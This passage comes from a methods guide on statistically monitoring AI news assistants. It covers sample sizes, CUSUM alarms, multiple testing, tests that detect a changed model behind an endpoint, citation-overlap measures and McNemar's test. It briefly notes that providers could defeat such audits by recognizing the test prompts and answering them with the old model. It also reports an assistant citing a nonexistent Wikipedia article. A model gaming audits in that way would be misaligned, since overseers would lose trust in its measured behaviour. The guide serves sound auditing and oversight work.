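So the tracker needs about 200 answers before the change and 200 after it. Smaller changes need far more:

| Rise in false answers | Independent answers needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | about 60 |
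| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 10% to 15% | about 700 |
| 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |

A tracker with 200 answers a month can miss a rise in false answers from 10% to 12%, which would give the public a fifth more false answers. If it finds no significant change, it should report the smallest change it could have detected.

### Why new questions are worth more than repeats

The formula assumes that answers are independent, but an assistant's answers to the same question are usually alike. In an extreme case, an assistant always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong and the rest right, so asking each question 20 times provides no more information than asking it once.

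The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between questions, so it is 1 in the extreme case and 0 when all questions have the same error rate. With *m* answers per question, the *design effect* shows how many times more answers a tracker needs because of the similarity:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = total answers / design effect

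Ten questions asked 20 times each produce 200 answers. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, and the effective sample size is 200/12.4, or about 16. More repeats would barely help, because ten questions with this correlation can never be worth more than 17 independent answers. Spreading the same 200 answers over more questions helps a great deal:

| Questions | Answers to each | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.6 |
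|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 20 | 10 | 31 |
| 40 | 5 | 59 |
| 100 | 2 | 125 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

With 200 questions and a ρ of 0.6, five repeats per question give each assistant an effective sample of 294 per round, and 20 repeats give it 323. The extra repeats quadruple the cost but add about 10% more information about the overall rate. It makes more sense to ask most questions a few times and keep 20 or more repeats for the few questions that researchers want to track individually.

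The value of ρ depends on the questions, so each tracker has to estimate its own value from a pilot. In Żatuchin's data on brand names, differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 84% of the variation in the varied set, but only 7% of the variation among the five versions of the gift question.

These calculations apply when each period uses different questions, or when the conclusion is about news questions in general. With a fixed panel, researchers can compare each question with its own earlier results, which removes much of the added uncertainty, but their conclusion then applies only to the questions in the panel.

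Answers can also be alike for reasons other than their wording. Ten questions about one earthquake may all fail because the assistant found the same outdated page, and 20 repeats sent within a minute will probably get the same search results. It helps to spread repeats over the day and to treat all the questions on one story as a group. To estimate the uncertainty, software can draw whole groups at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and recalculate the result each time. Drawing single answers instead would make the result look more certain than it is.

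### An alarm that adds up small rises

If a tracker runs a separate test at the 5% level each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. A stricter daily test would avoid this but would miss small, lasting rises.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. It adds up small excesses over several days:

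S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − r)

Here *x(t)* is the percentage of false answers on day *t*, and *r* is a reference value, usually halfway between the normal rate and the rate researchers want to detect. The total, *S*, starts at zero and never falls below it. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a limit, *h*.

Suppose the normal rate is 10%, the tracker collects 200 independent answers a day, and researchers want to detect a rise to 14%. They set *r* at 12% and *h* at 7 percentage points. In the example below, the true rate rises on day 5.

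| Day | False answers | Difference from 12% | Running total, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.0% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.0% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 13.5% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 15.0% | +3.0 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 12.5% | +0.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 16.0% | +4.0 | 9.0 (alarm) |

After the shift, the total grows by two points a day on average, so the alarm typically comes after about four days. With no change, a false alarm would occur only once every few years. No day in the table would have triggered a simple alarm set three standard deviations above normal, which is 16.4% here. That simple alarm would take five or six days on average to catch the same shift.

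CUSUM is very sensitive to errors in the normal rate. If the true rate had been 11% all along, the example would produce a false alarm about every three months. Two weeks of data, or 2,800 independent answers, would usually put the estimate within about 1.1 percentage points of the true rate, so a longer opening period is worthwhile. The news must also stay about equally difficult. A week of confusing stories can set off an alarm on fresh questions even if the assistant hasn't changed, so it is useful to run a second CUSUM on control questions.

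Researchers can set a firm limit on the total risk of a false alarm by using *e-values*. An e-value is a score whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values to monitor models continuously with a fixed set of prompts. In the example above, the score starts at 1. Each false answer multiplies it by 1.4 (14/10), and each other answer multiplies it by 0.956 (86/90). If the true rate stays at 10%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often researchers check it.

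If the rate were 14% from the start, this score would grow about fivefold a day and pass 20 on roughly the second day. But at the normal rate it shrinks to about a quarter of its value each day, so after a few quiet weeks it would be too small to respond quickly to a change. CUSUM avoids this because its total never falls below zero, but it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

### Watching hundreds of topics at once

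If researchers tested each of AI Watchman's 421 topics for a change at the 5% level, they could expect about 21 false alarms per system in each round, or about 105 across all five systems.

A rise that looks large can be weak evidence of a real change. GPT-5's refusals on abortion went from none of ten articles to two of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.47, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. Abortion also drew attention because it had the highest refusal rate of 52 categories, and the most extreme of many noisy results tends to exaggerate any real change.

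The simplest protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 421 topics, each p-value must be below 0.05/421, or 0.00012. The chance of any false alarm in the round is then at most 5%. But detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in a topic would require about 550 independent answers per period instead of 200, and few trackers could collect that many for every topic.

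A less strict method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, should keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported topics to about a tenth or less. Researchers list the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a limit, its rank × 0.10/421. The tenth topic, for example, has a limit of 0.0024. They find the last p-value on the list that is no larger than its limit, then report that topic and all those above it. This method suits a tracker whose alerts lead to further checks, but a public accusation against a company calls for the stricter correction.

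The best way to check an alarm is to test the topic again with new answers. If 21 topics raise false alarms in the first test, a second test at the 1% level should leave about one false alarm every five rounds. The second test should exclude the answers that triggered the alarm, because those were selected for being unusual. It should also start within hours, because a short-lived change may be over by the time of a later check and so look like a chance result.

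A tracker's automatic alerts should give the number of topics tested and use cautious wording. Metaxa and Engler, for example, write only that refusals on Israel "may have" increased.

### Testing whether the model has changed

The tests described so far look for changes in the answers to news questions. Other tests look for any change in the model behind an *endpoint*, the address at which a provider offers a particular model through its API. These tests can use questions unrelated to news, including ones with no right answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between a provider secretly substituting a different model for the one it advertises and a provider keeping the model's name and version but changing its configuration. The second is the more common worry for a news tracker that has pinned a version.

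**Model equality testing.** Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two collections of text. One collection comes from the endpoint today, and the other comes from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same character or token. It then calculates a distance called the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

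MMD = (average similarity within the old answers) + (average similarity within the new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

If nothing has changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. Software can show how large a distance chance can produce by repeatedly mixing the old and new answers, splitting them at random into two groups, and recalculating the distance. This gives the measure a p-value, which the embedding distances in the 2024 election study lacked.

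The team tested the method on open models that it had altered in known ways, including watermarking and *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting the mildest reduction in precision. It could also detect that a model had received extra training on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

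In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's published versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Outsiders have no published copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. The *rank-based uniformity test*, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, is even more restricted because it requires a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. It compares an endpoint's answer with about 100 answers from that copy, and it needs the copy's token probabilities.

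**Log-probability tracking.** A few hundred answers cost little once but add up if a tracker collects them every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper signal. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the team averages them over several requests and compares two periods:

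S = (1/k) Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Here *a(i)* and *b(i)* are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *k* is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

The team tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models and measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, returned log-probabilities.

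In the second half of 2025, the team checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. With over 4,500 comparisons a day, a test at the 5% level would have produced more than 200 false signals daily. The team therefore counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They suggest CUSUM as a possible alternative.

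All 37 detected changes remain unconfirmed. Two providers declined to give details, although one said it made changes regularly, and two others did not reply. Chance is unlikely to explain many of the 37 because the detection rule was strict, but the rule could also have missed smaller changes. The 19 endpoints run by OpenAI showed no changes. Their records cover a combined 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

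In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieved similar accuracy without log-probabilities. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change to the model makes no visible difference. When two tokens are nearly tied, the first token varies between requests, and even a tiny change to the model can make it return the same one every time.

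To find such prompts, the software sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. For every later check, it collects three new answers per prompt and calculates the *total variation distance*:

TV = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Here *p(i)* and *q(i)* are the shares of the old and new answers that begin with token *i*. If two tokens were equally likely, three new answers would give an average distance of 0.25 by chance. If new answers now always began with one of them, the distance would be 0.5. Averaging over five prompts and several days makes these two cases easier to tell apart.

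In laboratory tests, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, and the next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at that cost. The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January 2026.

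B3IT does not work on every endpoint. In a broader search, the team found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 endpoints, and two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible. The prompts also rarely work for a different model, so the search has to start again after a major update. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* uses fixed prompts, which avoids this search.

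**Simple choices.** Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their target is resellers that may secretly supply a cheaper model. They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because each model has its own favourites. For each of five prompts, a chi-squared test compares 50 new choices with 1,000 stored ones:

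χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The five p-values then go into a *Cauchy combination*, which keeps strong evidence from one prompt from disappearing among weak results from the others:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − p(j))]

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. For four models the team examined closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. A check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to collect the stored answers.

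| Test | Access needed | Cost | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, and answers from a trusted copy or an earlier date | Under $1 per audit | Median power of 77.4% with 10 answers per prompt |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.915 |
| B3IT | Text, at temperature zero | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.90 |
| Simple choices | Text, and stored answers from the official model | $0.003–0.048 per check | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models |

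The last column can't be used to rank the tests, because the simple-choice test had to detect a completely different model, which is much easier than detecting the slight alterations used to evaluate B3IT and log-probability tracking. Providers could defeat any of these tests by recognizing the prompts and answering them with the old model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* cites research by Cai and colleagues that found tests based on software alone unreliable against subtle substitutions.

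### What a change in the model means for news answers

A detected change may not affect answers about news at all. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, and found that MMD accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Nobody has measured this relationship for news questions. Log-probability tracking found 37 changes, one of which was probably just a change in how the software turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. An alarm from one of these tests is a good reason to run the full news panel that day, but it is not evidence that the answers have become better or worse.

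The cause may also lie outside the model. When Miao and colleagues changed the instructions and settings but kept the same model, their test often showed a mismatch. Asking DeepSeek's model for direct answers, lowercase text or a particular output format made it fail almost every check. The test cannot distinguish a new model from a new system prompt, an added search tool or another change in the service.

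A change that affects only some requests is harder to catch. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure reduced the quality of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that peak rate, only two or three requests in a 15-request check would be affected on average, which might not change the score enough to raise an alarm.

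News answers can also change while all these tests show a stable model. The tests usually send short prompts to an API without search, so they cannot detect a new search index, a publisher's block or a change in which pages the assistant uses. They can also miss changes made only in the consumer product. On three occasions in 2025, altered system prompts affected Grok's answers to users on X, which xAI attributed to rogue employees or a faulty update. Testing the Grok model through the API would probably have found nothing unusual, because those instructions were part of the product on X.

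## Measuring changes in the sources that assistants cite

A tracker needs to record an assistant's sources separately from its wording, because either can change without the other. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, 50 times each from two countries. Answers that shared more sources were only slightly more alike. Even when ChatGPT ran the same search and cited the same websites, its lists had an average similarity of 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.73 for all its answers.

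Where possible, that record should include the searches an assistant ran, the pages it retrieved and the pages it cited. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) obtained all three for ChatGPT by replaying 651 questions through OpenAI's API, which returns the search queries and a ranked list of pages. ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

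Some of the advantage of a high rank comes from position alone. In a separate experiment with eight sources in varying order, the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it was listed first and 43% when it was listed last. Reordering the list can therefore change the citations even if the model and the pages stay the same. Ordinary Google results cannot replace the assistant's own list, because 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. Replays are also limited, because Gemini's API does not return a ranked list and an API may cite very different pages from the app.

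### How much two lists of links overlap

The usual measure is *Jaccard overlap*, the number of links that two lists share divided by the number of different links in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a tracker asks who is running for governor of Arizona on two consecutive days and gets these links:

| Link | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State's candidate list | Yes | Yes |
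| Wikipedia article on the race | Yes | Yes |
| Associated Press story | Yes | Yes |
| Arizona Republic, Monday's story | Yes | No |
| Ballotpedia page | Yes | No |
| Arizona Republic, Tuesday's story | No | Yes |
| KJZZ radio story | No | Yes |

The lists share three of the seven distinct links between them, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If the tracker counts outlets instead of pages, the Arizona Republic appears on both days and the overlap rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Page overlap helps show whether the assistant is citing new stories, while outlet overlap helps show whether it still relies on the same newsrooms.

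Jaccard scores can make the overlap between two lists seem smaller than it is. Three of Monday's five links appeared again on Tuesday, so 60% recurred, but the Jaccard score is 43% because it divides those three links by the seven distinct links cited across both days. For lists of equal length, the share that recurs is 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score.

The score also depends on the length of the lists. If an assistant cites three pages one day and ten the next, including the original three, the overlap is 0.30 even though it kept every original page. A tracker should publish the overlap, the average number of links and the share of answers without any. An answer without links may mean that the assistant did not search. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death in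 September 2025, and a version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search reported that he was alive.

### Chance from day to day, drift over weeks

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode daily from 24 January to 20 March 2026. The questions were in German and concerned products and services in Switzerland, such as sports shoes and phone contracts. The average overlap between sources cited on consecutive days was 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject. By the formula above, a score of 0.35 means that two equally long lists share about half their sources, although the team took it to mean that about 65% of sources change overnight.

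Most of this turnover was random variation between runs rather than drift. When the team repeated the questions up to ten times within 24 hours, the overlap was 0.32 to 0.43, almost the same as between days. Overlap also varied by product, from 0.23 for ChatGPT to 0.51 for Gemini. Comparing one list from Monday with one from Tuesday would therefore mostly measure chance.

As in model equality testing, the remedy is to compare the similarity within each period with the similarity between periods. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a formula of this kind to compare assistants, and it works for lists of links too:

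excess change = ½ (overlap within May + overlap within June) − overlap between May and June

Suppose the sources cited in repeated answers overlap by 0.38 within May and 0.36 within June, but by only 0.22 between the two months. The average overlap within a month is 0.37, so the sources changed by 0.15 more than chance would explain.

Schulte and colleagues compared only neighbouring days, so they could have missed slow drift. Kirsten and colleagues sent the same queries to several search products in July or August 2025 and again about two months later. The links in Google's AI Overviews had an overlap of 0.18 between the two rounds, compared with 0.45 for ordinary Google results. Yet the share of relevant topics that the answers covered stayed largely stable. That share measures only breadth, so an answer could score the same while getting a fact wrong. The study also took only one answer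 per query in each round, so the 0.18 reflects both drift and chance variation between answers.

Chen and Koudas could separate the two. They put their 651 questions, all about home internet service in the United States, to three products every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They then counted each page's citations in every two-week window and asked whether the pages of a website that were popular in one window remained popular in later ones. Within a single window, 63–67% of the variation in citation counts was repeatable, and the rest was chance. The shared part then faded at different rates:

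| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation still shared two weeks later | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Variation still shared ten weeks later | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| Answers with no citation | 30.8% | 15.6% | 95.8% |

Perplexity cited nothing in most answers, so its result rests on few citations. All three series came from APIs, and those for ChatGPT and Gemini used small models. Chen and Koudas attribute the drift to changes in search results over the weeks and to the model rewriting its search queries for every answer. Two ChatGPT runs on the same day had almost no search queries in common, with an overlap of 0.027.

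Neither daily study included news questions. Kirsten and colleagues included politics, but they collected their trending-news queries on 15 September, too late for the first round. News citations should also vary randomly, because an assistant still has to write searches and choose pages. The amount of change may differ, though, because new stories appear every hour, and even a perfectly consistent assistant would replace many of its news sources overnight. News citations are also spread more widely across websites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten search assistants in March 2026 and found that the top 20 websites typically received 30.7% of citations for news questions, compared with 46.8% for product questions. A news tracker therefore needs its own baseline, ideally measured by repeating the same questions within an hour.

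### Which outlets, how old, and do they support the answer?

Overlap shows that the cited sources have changed but not which outlets gained or lost citations. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) defines two measures for this. *Citation share* is an outlet's citations divided by all citations. *Prevalence* is the share of answers that cite the outlet at least once.

One assistant can include a publisher in more of its answers than another does, yet give it a smaller share of its links. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four assistants in October and November 2025. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. But *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Guardian received 27% of ChatGPT's links to publishers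 and 37% of Gemini's. ChatGPT presumably linked to more publishers per answer, which reduced the Guardian's share. With 100 queries, the margin of error on the 58% and 53% figures is about ten points each, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

Sielinski, who works for a company that sells this kind of measurement, found the same problem with product queries. In a sample of 200 queries about running gear, Tom's Guide had a citation share of 9.5% and Runner's World 6.0%, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Gaps of less than five to seven percentage points were often too small to distinguish from sampling noise. To calculate these intervals, a tracker should resample whole answers rather than individual links.

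A tracker can also report *top-20 share*, the percentage of citations that go to the 20 most-cited outlets, which is easy to understand. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the 20 most-cited news outlets received 67.3% of news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Perplexity's Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, was higher than its top-20 share would suggest because Perplexity cited many outlets only once or twice.

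The *age* of a cited page is the time from its publication to the answer. The median age is more informative than the mean, which one old encyclopedia page can distort. If the median rises from six hours to three days on questions about the day's news, the search index may have stopped updating, even if the answers still look normal. This measure works best with fresh questions, because a page cited repeatedly for a fixed question about a finished event gets a day older every day through no fault of the assistant. The record should include both the original publication date and the date of the last edit, and undated pages should be counted as a separate group.

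Checking whether a page supports a claim takes more work. Earlier research that Sielinski reviews uses *citation precision*, the share of links whose page supports the attached claim, and *citation recall*, the share of claims that at least one linked page supports. Suppose an answer makes five claims and has eight links. If six of the links support their claims, precision is 75%. If those six links are attached to only three of the claims, recall is 60%. Both figures are necessary because an assistant could improve its precision by removing weak links, which would leave more claims without a source.

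Some of the links that assistants cite are dead. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged answers about the news, one ChatGPT answer linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Press Gazette quotes the researchers' finding that neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists. A dead link can also point to a page that once existed, and only a saved or archived copy can show which is the case.

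### Citations to deleted pages

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when cited pages disappear. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine websites that accept posts from the public. The articles covered a made-up concept, a made-up product and an opinion on an existing topic. They contained distinctive phrases or figures that the team could recognize in answers. The team queried ten assistants daily for 15 days and deleted all the articles after day 11's measurements.

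Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, began citing the made-up concept on the first day and was still citing the deleted pages on days 12 to 15. Several other assistants also still cited deleted pages a few times. Citations to the opinion articles had stopped by day 12, while Qwen stopped citing the made-up product and two other assistants started. The team suggests that the assistants were using cached copies or outdated search indexes. The experiment ended four days after the deletion, so it cannot show how long such citations last.

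A newspaper that withdraws a false story faces a similar delay, though the length may differ. Nobody else had written about the made-up concept, so the search had few pages to return in place of the deleted ones, whereas a major news story has many other pages that an assistant could cite instead. The risk is probably greater for a local story that only one outlet covered. Trackers can keep a list of withdrawn and corrected articles and record the last date on which each assistant cited the old version. The same list would help them follow propaganda sites whose operators write pages for assistants to find.

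### What the Canadian AI News Audit found

Source tracking can also show what news organizations get in return when assistants use their reporting. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested this in Canada on 27 and 28 February 2026. It turned each of 140 articles from that month, 20 from each of seven outlets, into questions for the cheaper models of four companies, with search on. An ordinary question might ask what was happening with suburban malls and condo development around Toronto. A judge model then compared the answer with the original article. In another version, the question named the outlet and asked for sources.

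| Model | Covered the article's distinctive reporting, ordinary question | Linked to a Canadian news site, ordinary question | Linked to a Canadian news site, outlet named and sources requested | Named the outlet, same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 45% | 91% | 74% |

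On ordinary questions, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Only 1–16%, depending on the model, named "the outlet", which apparently means the one that had published the article. Counting only links would therefore not have shown how rarely readers saw who had done the reporting.

Bridgman and Owen conclude that better crediting of sources depends on how the models are designed, since they gave credit when asked. How often the models named an outlet is weak evidence for this, because a model could repeat the name from the question. Links are a better test. Asking for credit improved linking by GPT-5 mini and Grok but made almost no difference for Claude or Gemini.

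An assistant can cover an article's story without having read the article. Answers covered 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, and Bridgman and Owen think the models usually found the same story on a free site. In a small check of the consumer apps, Claude gave facts from the Toronto Star's reporting on a cancelled condo project but credited them to Toronto Life, a free secondary source. A tracker has to compare publication times and read the stories to credit the right newsroom, because the citation only identifies the page the assistant used.

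The audit's ranking of outlets is less useful for this purpose because it comes from a separate test with search off. CBC News was mentioned as a source most often, with 238 mentions, followed by the Globe and Mail with 93. The Toronto Star had 10. Grok's models produced 95% of these mentions, so the ranking mostly shows which outlets one company's models named from memory.

The audit cost about $252 in API fees, so it is cheap enough to repeat each month with new articles. In March 2026, no Canadian news organization had a licensing deal comparable to those of American and British publishers, and the largest Canadian publishers were suing OpenAI. If the parties settle or a court decides the case, the February figures could serve as a baseline for later audits.

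### How blocks and licences change the sources

A website can use a public file called *robots.txt* to list the crawlers it wants to keep out. Companies often run one crawler to collect training text and another to fetch pages while a user waits. Blocking the first affects what later models learn, while blocking the second can change answers almost immediately. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), reputable news sites blocked a growing number of AI crawlers between September 2023 and May 2025.

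The IPPR study offers good evidence that access rules affect which sources assistants cite. The BBC, which blocks AI crawlers, did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini, but Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of their answers. In January 2026, publishers could keep their content out of Gemini, but not out of AI Overviews, without affecting their place in Google Search. Differences between the products may also have contributed to the gap, since *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that found little overlap among the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

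Assistants sometimes cite publishers that try to block them. Perplexity cited the BBC in 36% of its answers despite the broadcaster's restrictions. The infrastructure company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has updated its agreements with outside crawling companies to make sure they do too.

Licensing agreements can give some AI companies access to outlets that block others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and other newspapers that admitted OpenAI's crawlers under such agreements but shut out its competitors. It is harder to show that a licence makes an assistant cite an outlet more often. The Guardian has a deal with OpenAI and was ChatGPT's top news source, but it was also Gemini's, so the deal cannot fully explain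 its ranking.

A block by one outlet also raises the other outlets' citation shares. The BBC received 41% of the news links in AI Overviews. If Google removed those links and replaced none of them, an outlet with a 10% share would rise to 17% (10/59) without gaining any citations. Its prevalence would stay the same, which makes prevalence the better measure around the date of a block. Trackers should save each major outlet's robots.txt file daily and record when licences begin and end, so they can compare the dates of any changes with changes in citations.

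A company that is neither the publisher nor the assistant's provider can also change which sources an assistant cites. According to Search Engine Journal, several commercial trackers reported in September 2025 that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations had collapsed within weeks. Google had just removed a setting that let data companies fetch up to 100 search results at once. Kevin Indig, an adviser to the software-review company G2, thought this had probably stopped firms that supply OpenAI from getting lower-ranked results, where Reddit threads often appear. Semrush, which sells search-marketing data, questioned that explanation, and nobody has proved it. If Indig was right, most of the lost citations should have been to pages that ranked below Google's first page of results. Checking this would require saved Google rankings from before the change. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*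 (2026) reported another drop in August 2026.

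## Comparing versions and finding the cause of a change

A lasting change in an assistant's answers may mean that the provider changed the model, its instructions or its search tool, or that the web changed. The simplest case is a new version released while the old one is still available. Researchers can then ask both versions the same questions in the same hour, so that neither has newer reports to draw on.

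### Four hundred questions, two versions

Suppose the old version gets 352 of 400 questions right (88%) and the new version gets 338 right (84.5%).

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 320 | 32 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 30 |

Both versions answered the same questions, so neither could have had an easier set. The usual way to compare two percentages instead treats them as results from separate sets of questions. This gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points for the difference and a p-value of 0.15, so a researcher would report no significant change.

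*McNemar's test*, which dates from 1947, takes account of this by using only the 50 questions on which the versions differ. If the versions are equally good, each of those questions is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. With *b* questions that only the old version got right and *c* that only the new one did:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (32 − 18)² / 50 = 3.92

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.048. *Fixes* and *breaks*, the terms in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), are convenient names for the 18 gains and 32 losses. The change in accuracy is (18 − 32)/400, or −3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to a loss of about seven points. The evidence for a decline is therefore borderline, and the choice of formula can push it to either side of the 5% line:

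| Version of McNemar's test | p-value for 32 breaks and 18 fixes |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.048 |
| Mid-p | 0.049 |
| Exact | 0.065 |
| Standard with continuity correction | 0.066 |
| Exact, looking only for a decline | 0.032 |

The exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 32 to 18. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the tests in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test was too cautious, and its false-alarm rate hardly exceeded 3% when the target was 5%. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, and it was much better at detecting real differences, so it is a sensible default for a tracker.

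*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the last test in the table. The paper is for engineers who have made a model cheaper to run and want to know whether the change made it worse. A news tracker also needs to detect improvements, so its test should be two-sided. Researchers should choose between the one-sided and two-sided versions before they see the answers.

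### Changed answers that mean nothing

Some answers change even when the version stays the same. Kübler and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, 25,282 test questions at temperature zero. Running the same command again switched 1.3% of the marks between right and wrong, and changing the hardware or software that ran the model switched 2.4–2.8%. At those rates, about five to 11 marks would change on 400 questions. A news assistant will probably have more changes, and running the old version a second time shows how many.

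Chance creates fixes and breaks in roughly equal numbers, which does not bias McNemar's test but makes a real decline harder to detect. For example, if the new version had 57 breaks and 43 fixes, the net loss would still be 14 questions, but the p-value would rise from 0.048 to 0.16.

The number of changed marks is, by itself, a poor measure of lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of running the same Llama model at lower numerical precision. One changed 8.7% of the marks and left accuracy almost unchanged, while the other changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. With so many questions, chance would almost never produce a drop that large.

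They also suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to change, since these add cost without helping the test. In ten runs of a 12,032-question test, 5,604 questions never switched. The remaining questions captured 86–89% of the switches that appeared when the team compared the original model with two lower-precision versions. A tracker could shorten a fixed panel this way, but it should keep a random sample of the questions that the old version always answered correctly, because a provider's new rule may block them.

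### Reading the breaks and fixes

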